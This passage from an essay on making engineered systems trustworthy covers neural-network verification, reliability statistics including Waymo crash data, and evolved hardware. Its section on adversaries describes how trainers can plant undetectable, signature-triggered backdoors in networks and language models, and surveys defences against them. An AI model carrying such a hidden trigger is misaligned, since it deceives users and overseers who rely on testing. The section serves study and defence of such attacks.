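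Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast. LeCates and Wu note that α-CROWN is part of both top-ranked verifiers in two successive VNN-COMP contests.

### Branch and bound

In a larger network, even the best slopes usually leave some gap between the bounds and the true values. Verifiers then combine bounds with case splits in a search called branch and bound, which Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. The search forms a tree that starts from the whole problem, and each split fixes one ReLU as on or off. At every node the verifier recomputes the bounds, with fewer approximations because more ReLUs are fixed. If the bounds rule out a violation, the verifier discards that node and everything below it. If it finds an actual input that violates the property, it stops and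 reports that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it picks another ReLU and splits again.

With the slope fixed at 0, verifying the example network takes one split. The bound at the root is 20, which does not prove the property. In each of the two branches, the network is linear and the bound is exactly 10, so the search ends.

The search can still take exponentially long, since the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In practice, the running time depends on how early the bounds succeed. With 30 undecided ReLUs, a bound that succeeds after five splits removes the need to check 2²⁵ combinations (about 34 million) individually.

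Elsaleh and colleagues save further work by recording combinations of unit states that the verifier has ruled out and reusing them in later queries. Suppose a verifier finds that no violation is possible with unit 3 on and unit 7 off when each pixel may change by up to four steps of brightness. The same must be true when each pixel may change by up to two steps, because every image in the smaller set is also in the larger one. Engineers run such series of queries when they look for the largest change that a network can tolerate. Reuse made verification up to 1.9 times faster, which is useful but does little to offset exponential growth.

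### Training for provability

Engineers can also change the network. Consider this one:

y = 10 − ReLU(10 − x)

It too outputs the smaller of x and 10. But plain interval bounds prove the property immediately, since a ReLU is never negative and subtracting a non-negative number from 10 gives at most 10. So two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

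Certified training takes advantage of this by computing bounds during training. It penalises the network for wrong answers on the training images, and also whenever the bounds don't rule out a wrong answer somewhere in the set of images around a training image. The training algorithm then favours weights that give tight bounds even when the bounds are quick to compute. This gives designers of learned systems some of the freedom that Klein's team had to make seL4 easier to prove correct, though they use it through the loss function instead of choosing the structure themselves.

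This kind of training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six classifiers trained with a recent method. Provable accuracy here means the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved that no permitted change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. The permitted change is the maximum number of steps, out of 255, by which each colour value may move.

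| Images | Permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Provable accuracy is 13 to 25 percentage points lower than ordinary accuracy. Training for provability also lowers ordinary accuracy, which exceeds 95% on CIFAR-10 in networks trained without regard to proof.

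Part of the gap reflects the verifier's limits rather than the network's. On the wide CIFAR-10 network with a permitted change of 2, the verifier ran out of time for 14% of the questions. If all of those were provable, the network's provable accuracy would be about 75%, so better verifiers might narrow this gap considerably. They can't do much for the standard network with a permitted change of 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the full range. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of that network's images, so for about a fifth of all test images the network is right but some permitted change makes it wrong.

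### Randomized smoothing

The methods described so far go through a network layer by layer and take more computation as the network grows. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its standard form in 2019. Their method replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which runs the original on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

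Take a classifier that answers "over" if x is above 10 and "under" otherwise. Let the input be 12 and the noise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A noisy copy is above 10 unless the noise is below −2, so the answer is "over" with a probability of 97.7%. If someone moves the input slightly, most of the noisy copies still fall in the same region as before, and the probability can change only a little. Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how little. If the most common answer has probability p, greater than one half, the smoothed classifier keeps giving that answer for every change to the input shorter than

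σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2, so the answer stays the same down to an input of 10, where the original classifier's answer changes. The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size or to a circuit that evolved.

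Nobody can calculate p for a real network, so people estimate it by sampling. Suppose 977 out of 1,000 noisy copies give the answer "over". One can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 95.7%, which reduces the guaranteed distance from 2 to about 1.7. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with a small, known chance that the sample was unlucky and the certificate is wrong. More samples reduce this risk or increase the distance, but require running the network more times for each input.

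The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and noise makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes with a total (Euclidean) length below 0.5. Changing one colour value of a single pixel by half its full range reaches that limit.

### The yearly competition

VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, is the best source on what verifiers can do, because the organisers run all of them on the same questions and on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven verifiers and 25 sets of questions. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, earned nothing if they ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the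 points so that each set of questions had equal weight.

The networks ranged from 100 parameters, in an artificial test, to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. One network with 275 parameters came from the problem of proving that a learned controller keeps a small drone stable.

α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound, won in 2025 by answering 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%. It won again in July 2026, with 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%. By then the main track also included most of the sets that had been optional in 2025. The totals make verification look easier than it is, because 1,080 of the questions each year were about tiny text classifiers and α,β-CROWN answered all of them. Its results on individual sets vary much more:

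| Networks | Parameters | Answered in 2025 | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifiers | about 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

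Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, although the comparison is not quite fair. There were only 18 questions about VGG-16, and some of them allowed changes to just one pixel. The transformer set also excluded questions that a basic CROWN method could easily answer.

A verifier can also show that a network lacks a property, by finding a counterexample. Of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 answers in 2026, 1,182 were counterexamples. For a set of traffic-sign recognisers, it found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties and proved none.

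Many of the questions go beyond small changes to one image. One set tests networks that serve as safety certificates for control tasks, where the property must hold for every state within the system's limits, not just near an example. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these questions, proving six properties and refuting six. Another set tests networks used inside computer systems, for example to estimate how many records a database query will return. Some of its questions ask whether a larger input always gives a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that set. The case for proving properties of trained networks is strongest for networks like the control ones, which have between two and six inputs, each with a physical meaning, because people can often write down what such a network should do for every input.

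The contest has also exposed wrong proofs. In 2025 one set consisted of 50 questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was probably the result of a bug. The verifiers CORA and NeuralSAT reported 18 and 12 proofs respectively. The scoring still gave both of them points for these, and Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future contests should use the known answers. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers in the main track as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one such answer.

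The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It answered 3,108 questions, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. That record is impressive for a program written largely by AI, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct. Most network verifiers have nothing comparable to Lean's kernel, so a user who receives the answer "proved" has to trust the whole program. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program could check. The organisers can already check counterexamples independently by running the network on them.

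### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, and it also uses exponentials. Fixing every ReLU as on or off makes an ordinary ReLU network linear, but a transformer stays nonlinear because of these multiplications and exponentials, so a verifier needs separate bounds for each.

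The two transformers in VNN-COMP are tiny, with two and three layers and three attention heads each. Both replace layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The properties to be proved allow each colour value to change by one step out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties in 2026, two fewer than the year before.

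A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 that year, but there are reasons to doubt this result. The set's creators had removed nearly all questions with a known counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. In other sets, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

None of the sets that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a language model itself. The closest is the set of text classifiers. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The set's creators reworded each such sentence in many ways, by changing letters and words and by having another language model paraphrase it, and then took the smallest box that contains the numbers for all the versions. The property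 to prove is that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Neither result applies directly to sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box, and the language model may not convert any sentence into that point. A proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. The language model, which has far more parameters than the small network, also remains unverified.

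In 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT* as a step towards computing bounds for large GPT models.

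## The case for relying on measured performance

Nobody has proved that a car's learned driving software is safe, and no verifier in VNN-COMP could come close. Driverless taxis still carry passengers every day, and anyone with the records can count how often they crash. A third camp holds that these counts are the evidence that matters.

On this view, a system deserves trust if it rarely fails in use, and people can measure how often it fails without knowing how it works. The same measure applies to a rule-based controller, a trained network, an evolved circuit and a human driver. Investigators can recognise a collision without a mathematical definition of a pedestrian. The failure rate also includes failures caused by faults in the hardware or the specification.

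Existing practice supports relying on measured performance, since people already trust their lives to software that has rarely been proved correct. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, although *Design for Validation* reports that their head of avionics admitted they could not fully verify its software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

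Even the case for proof relies on measurement, such as the count of bugs that Csmith found in CompCert. Such counts are rare, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

### The 3/n bound

If a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 2% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, and one that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance. Passing 300 tests without a failure therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

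For any other n, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the system or the number of possible inputs. If a program passes all 3,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses, even if it has 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs. Dijkstra was right, though, that sampling can't show a program to be free of bugs.

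For a system that runs continuously, n is measured in hours. The usual target for catastrophic failures on airliners is fewer than one per billion hours. Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one device running day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 devices. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

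The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system only just meets it, there is still about a 10% chance that the system will fail at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

### Attempts to get round the bound

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the main shortcuts and found that none worked for failures this rare.

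One shortcut is to extrapolate with a reliability growth model. Programmers usually repair a program each time it fails a test, and the model uses the falling failure rate to estimate the latest version's reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed the trend would continue until the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight was one in a billion. On that assumption, finding the last bug alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

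Progress slows because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In another project, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, and each fails once in a million runs, two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Nobody can establish independence for very reliable programs, because joint failures would be too rare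 to observe. Butler and Finelli give an example in which the versions fail together 1,000 times more often than independence predicts, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure.

People could also add what they know about how the system was built. Littlewood and Strigini do this with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with the test results. For an observer with no prior belief, a thousand hours without failure gives the system even odds of surviving another thousand. Anyone who concludes from this test that the system will probably last a million hours must have more or less believed it beforehand. That belief might be reasonable, but the test provides little evidence for it.

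The prospects are better for systems that rarely have to act, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed one that fails at most once in 10 million demands, so 30 million trials without a failure would be enough. If a simulated demand takes a tenth of a second, one computer could run them in 35 days. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured usefully in some cases but not all. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

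### Driverless cars

Cars crash far more often than flight controls fail, so measuring safety is more practical for cars. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles of driving this would require. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n bound, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the fleet's fatality rate was 20% lower than the human one would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars.

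*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates such as the 11 billion miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a 20% improvement, since such a fleet would have about 95 deaths over that distance, but it matters a great deal for larger improvements. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive.

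*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, offers another reply: nobody would build such a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. It adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, because confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence people had before it.

Since then, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven much of that distance with paying passengers. Two sets of results are the most useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's cars with all human drivers in four urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo publishes its own comparison for five areas, with human crash rates adjusted to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

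| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Fleet's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million, to 2024 | serious enough to report to police | 64 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | any reported injury | about 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | any airbag deployed | about 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
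| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | serious injury or death | about 3 | 94% | 82–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of fleet crashes and treat the human rate as exact. They account for chance but not bias, which is the greater worry here. Operators have had to report even slight contact, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. The two methods agree closely on injuries. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%, and Waymo gives 82%.

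Both rely on Waymo for the number of miles. No other operator publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison, so outsiders can't calculate the other operators' crash rates. Waymo, which volunteers its figures, may also have the best record.

The human average is a fairly low standard because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that also used a tougher standard, drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than this second group, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

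In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found a bias that affects the injury figures more. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. It does not affect the 68% reduction, which covers crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

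Jang's study compares types of crash rather than crash rates, so it can also include operators that don't publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit them from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers, the two are equally common. The ratio was similar when Waymo was excluded, but the interval was much wider (0 to 0.45).

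Results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. But Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the human crash rate for all four cities, we would expect about two crashes over that distance.

Together, the studies make a strong case that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. They don't settle whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes, because even with no deaths, 220.6 million miles would fall short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock say are needed. Waymo also drove most of those miles after opening the service to the public, so Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release still holds.

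The same method would not work for aircraft either. Smart Cities Dive reports that IIHS put the fleet's rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is about one crash every 31,000 hours, so a large fleet has enough crashes to count, whereas a flight control system that met its target would produce almost none.

### Changed conditions and updates

The 3/n bound assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a system has passed 3 million tests, which puts the bound on its failure rate at about one in a million. If the system stays the same but 1% of its inputs are later of a new kind, on which it fails once in 100 times, its overall failure rate rises to about one in 10,000, or 100 times the bound.

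Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no significant snowfall, so its figures provide little evidence about driving in snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The National Academies consider a change of environment a particular problem for learned systems, which can't be trusted on inputs unlike their training data and are poor at recognising such inputs.

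Updates raise a similar problem, because a performance record applies only to the version that was measured. In January 1990, for example, AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours because of a fault in software that the company had installed on its switches the month before. Fixing a known bug can also introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out by testing except to run the repaired program for a long time.

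Waymo's 220.6 million miles come from many versions of its software. Restarting the count after every small change would be too strict, but there is no accepted way to decide how much of the old record still applies. The record can instead be used as evidence about the company's process for making updates. For an observer with no prior belief, n successes in n attempts give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so after ten safe updates there is still a one in 12 chance that the next is unsafe. This helps in judging whether a company is competent, but it is nowhere near enough for a flight control system.

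### Adversaries and hidden triggers

The bound also fails when an adversary chooses the input, because an error rate measured on random inputs does not limit how often the system fails on inputs selected to cause errors. The National Academies give the example of a photograph of a school bus that the image classifier AlexNet recognised correctly, but classified as an ostrich after a change too small for people to notice.

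An adversary who helps build a system can go further and hide a trigger in it, so that the system works normally until it receives a particular input. If the trigger is a single 128-bit number, a billion random tests per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding it. The measured failure rate would be zero, which would be accurate for ordinary use.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that explicitly engineered software can hide a trigger even from people who read all its source code. He described a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to every new version of itself, so the programmer can then delete them from the source. Anyone who reads the source of either program will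 find nothing wrong, and testers will find the password only if they happen to try it.

David A. Wheeler later developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. A second, unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting compiler then compiles the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. The method requires compilation to be repeatable, and it fails if the second compiler contains the same trick. Proofs about compiled programs, like those for Signal's protocol, are another defence, because they fail if the compiler alters the program in a way that violates the theorem.

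Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can do something similar to a learned system. In their first construction, the trainer alters a network so that it gives whatever answer the trainer wants when small details of the input carry a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody can find an input on which the original and altered networks differ in any practical amount of time. This holds as long as nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption that much of the internet's security also depends on. Someone who examined the network itself might still notice the alteration.

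The second construction hides the trigger even from someone who has the training data and can read every weight. It applies only to restricted types of network, in which the early weights are random and only the later ones are trained. The trainer tampers with the supposedly random weights. Detecting this would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, so the guarantee holds only if cryptographers are right to believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it.

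This result also limits what can be proved about such networks. A network can be tampered with so that, for every input, some small change to the input alters its answer. A fast, sound verifier would never certify that network as robust. If it did certify an honest network of the same type, it would distinguish the two, which no fast verifier can do under the cryptographic assumption.

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to ordinary neural networks and language models that a company releases in obfuscated form, though under stronger assumptions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) considers triggers that the attacker has to pick at random. A defender can efficiently detect these in decision trees but, again under cryptographic assumptions, not in circuits in general. This supports the advocates of explicit design, who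 prefer decision trees because people can read them.

A defender may not have to detect a trigger to stop it from working. Randomized smoothing works on tampered networks too, so a trigger that makes a small enough change to the input can't alter the smoothed answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, instead uses the structure of the correct answers. Suppose they follow a linear rule, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. A user who suspects an input x can pick r at random, run the network on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. Each of these inputs looks random on its own, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger. Repeating this with other values of r makes the result more reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this defence for linear rules, polynomials and some other functions, but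 no such rule is known for tasks like recognising dogs.

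## The case for copying biology, and how the results are checked

People and many animals recognise dogs in poor light, from odd angles and in breeds they have never seen, although nobody can state the rule they follow. A fourth camp concludes from such abilities that engineers should copy living systems. Brains have a very long operating history, so an engineer who copies one starts from a design that works. The engineer can also test the copy against the original. Even without a specification for a dog recogniser, they can show both the same pictures and count the disagreements.

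A neuroscientist's essay in The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, makes a broader case. Brains resist tiny changes to an image like the one that led AlexNet to classify a school bus as an ostrich, and if researchers learned why, they could build the same resistance into AI. People are also good at working out what an ambiguous instruction means, and understanding how they do it might help designers whose systems follow instructions literally but miss their intent. Finally, neuroscientists have spent decades making sense of complex networks in the brain, and researchers now apply their methods to artificial ones. This is a reason to study brains rather than to copy them, since the methods work on any network.

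The essay concedes that science can't yet explain why brains resist such changes and that people are not inherently safe. It therefore recommends copying only the useful parts.

### The objection to partial copies

Critics worry about this kind of selective copying. *Neuromorphic AI*, a page on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, describes AI that takes most of its functions from the human brain, perhaps without its makers understanding those functions more than they need to simulate them. The page calls such AI less safe than either whole brain emulation or AI designed from scratch. It might lack the advantages of both. Whole brain emulation, which simulates a complete brain, would reproduce human values accurately, while AI designed from scratch may be clean enough for good theoretical guarantees.

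In a 2022 series on brain-like AI, Steven Byrnes explains how copying only part of the brain could go wrong. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch during a lifetime, mainly the cortex, and a part that supplies innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. A company that copied only the first part would have a very capable learner but would have to invent its drives. If those drives left out whatever makes people care about each other, the system could understand people well and be indifferent to them. Byrnes thinks developers could either design drives that keep the system under control or find out how human social instincts work and copy those too.

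The objection is strong against a brain-like system with broad abilities, but it gives engineers today less reason to train a language model instead. Trained networks don't have a clean structure either, so a company that copies the brain gives up few guarantees. The objection also barely applies to a circuit of ten artificial neurons, because how far people can check a biologically inspired system depends a great deal on the system.

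### An evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a 1996 experiment that people still cite as a warning. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by keeping its output steadily high for one and steadily low for the other.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and gave the circuit no clock or outside components. Each cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

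The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The computer then kept the best string unchanged and replaced the other 49 with offspring of the better circuits. Each offspring mixed its parents' bits and had two or three random changes.

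A scoring rule like this is a kind of specification, and Thompson found it hard to get right. Earlier experiments failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, so small improvements did not raise it. Without two correction factors, the search also got stuck on useless circuits that copied the input straight to the output.

By about generation 4,100, the circuit had no visible faults. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

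Thompson then tested which cells mattered by fixing the output of one cell after another at a constant value and keeping the change if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the circuit's output, yet fixing their outputs made the circuit less reliable. One cell's output was not connected to anything, but fixing it severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

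No proof based on the wiring diagram could have accounted for these effects. In later work, a simulation of the circuit and a version built from separate chips both failed to distinguish the tones. Someone who model-checked the diagram would presumably have found that the design it showed didn't work, even though the physical circuit did.

The circuit also depended on where it had evolved. When Thompson loaded it onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population was nearly perfect there. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range that occurred during the experiment, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder.

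Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a worse failure on modern chips. They evolved a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of each other. The experiment was small, but it suggests that evolved circuits can depend on chance manufacturing differences that hardly affect an ordinary design.

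Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that scored well on all of them would probably be less fragile, but the evidence for this would still be statistical and would apply only to conditions like those tested.

Later analysis of this circuit showed that whenever the input goes high, the circuit settles into one fixed logical state within about 20 nanoseconds. It therefore starts afresh in every cycle of the tone, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over weeks. The analysts still couldn't explain how the circuit measured the length of a pulse. People can sometimes establish a useful property of a system without knowing how it does its job.

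### An evolved antenna

NASA launched three small satellites with evolved antennas in March 2006 for its Space Technology 5 mission. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, explain that engineers chose a single wire as the basic form and a program searched for a good shape, scoring candidates in a simulator. The result looked organic, and expert designers would probably not have thought of it. It took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for a conventional antenna.

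Lohn, Hornby and colleagues then built the evolved antennas, measured them, and compared them with a helical antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. During qualification testing, NASA changed the mission's requirements. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team adjusted the scoring, evolved new designs, and built and tested prototypes within a month. NASA approved one of these for the satellites, and it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

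NASA could accept the antenna without a theory of why its shape worked, because the requirements covered measurable properties, such as how strongly the antenna radiates in each direction. An antenna has no memory, so its response to a signal doesn't depend on earlier ones. Its response also changes smoothly with angle and frequency, so measurements at closely spaced points are good evidence about the points in between. The tone circuit, by contrast, had many internal loops and unexplained interactions. Evolving the antenna in a simulator also kept the design from depending on the quirks of one piece of metal. The design could have depended on errors in the simulator, but measuring the finished antenna would have exposed them.

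### Proofs about spiking neurons

Spiking networks are easier to reason about than the tone circuit, because an engineer can write down the rule that each neuron follows. The most common is the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Each neuron has a potential, part of which leaks away at every step. Incoming pulses then add to what is left, or subtract from it if the connection has a negative weight. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks Based on Quotient Abstractions*, write the rule as

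p(t + 1) = max(0, r · p(t) + Σ wᵢ · yᵢ(t))

Here p is the potential, r is the fraction that remains after the leak, wᵢ is the weight of connection i, and yᵢ(t) is 1 if a pulse arrives on that connection at step t and 0 if not. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its potential returns to zero.

Suppose that r is 0.5, the threshold is 10, and the neuron has one input with a weight of 6. If a pulse arrives at every step, the potential goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, and the neuron fires. If pulses arrive at most every second step, it never fires. Like the proofs about loops, the proof of this uses an invariant, which is that the potential is at most 8 just after a pulse. This is true after the first pulse, which brings the potential to 6. By the next pulse, the potential has leaked at least twice, so at most 2 remains, and the pulse raises it to at most 8.

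Other properties concern exact times. A timed automaton is a finite set of states together with clocks, and it can change state only when the clocks meet stated conditions. For example, a neuron that fires might enter a resting state, reset its clock to zero, and stay there until the clock reads 2 milliseconds. A model checker can then prove that no two spikes are less than 2 milliseconds apart. The clock can take infinitely many values, but the checker only needs to distinguish finitely many groups of them. De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa modelled leaky integrate-and-fire neurons this way in 2020, as Zandian Jazi and colleagues recount. One property they set out to verify was that a neuron with constant input fires regularly.

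Biological neurons are also noisy, so the same input doesn't always produce a spike. Probabilistic model checking represents this noise by giving each step between states a probability. The checker then calculates how likely a property is to hold, instead of estimating it from sample runs.

Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, used a checker called PRISM on circuits of one to three neurons. They proved that a single neuron always enters a recovery period after firing. For two neurons that inhibit each other, they proved that, with probability 1, one eventually stops firing for good while the other continues. For a circuit where two neurons feed a third, they proved that, with one choice of weights, the third fires only if both others do. Each check took less than half a second.

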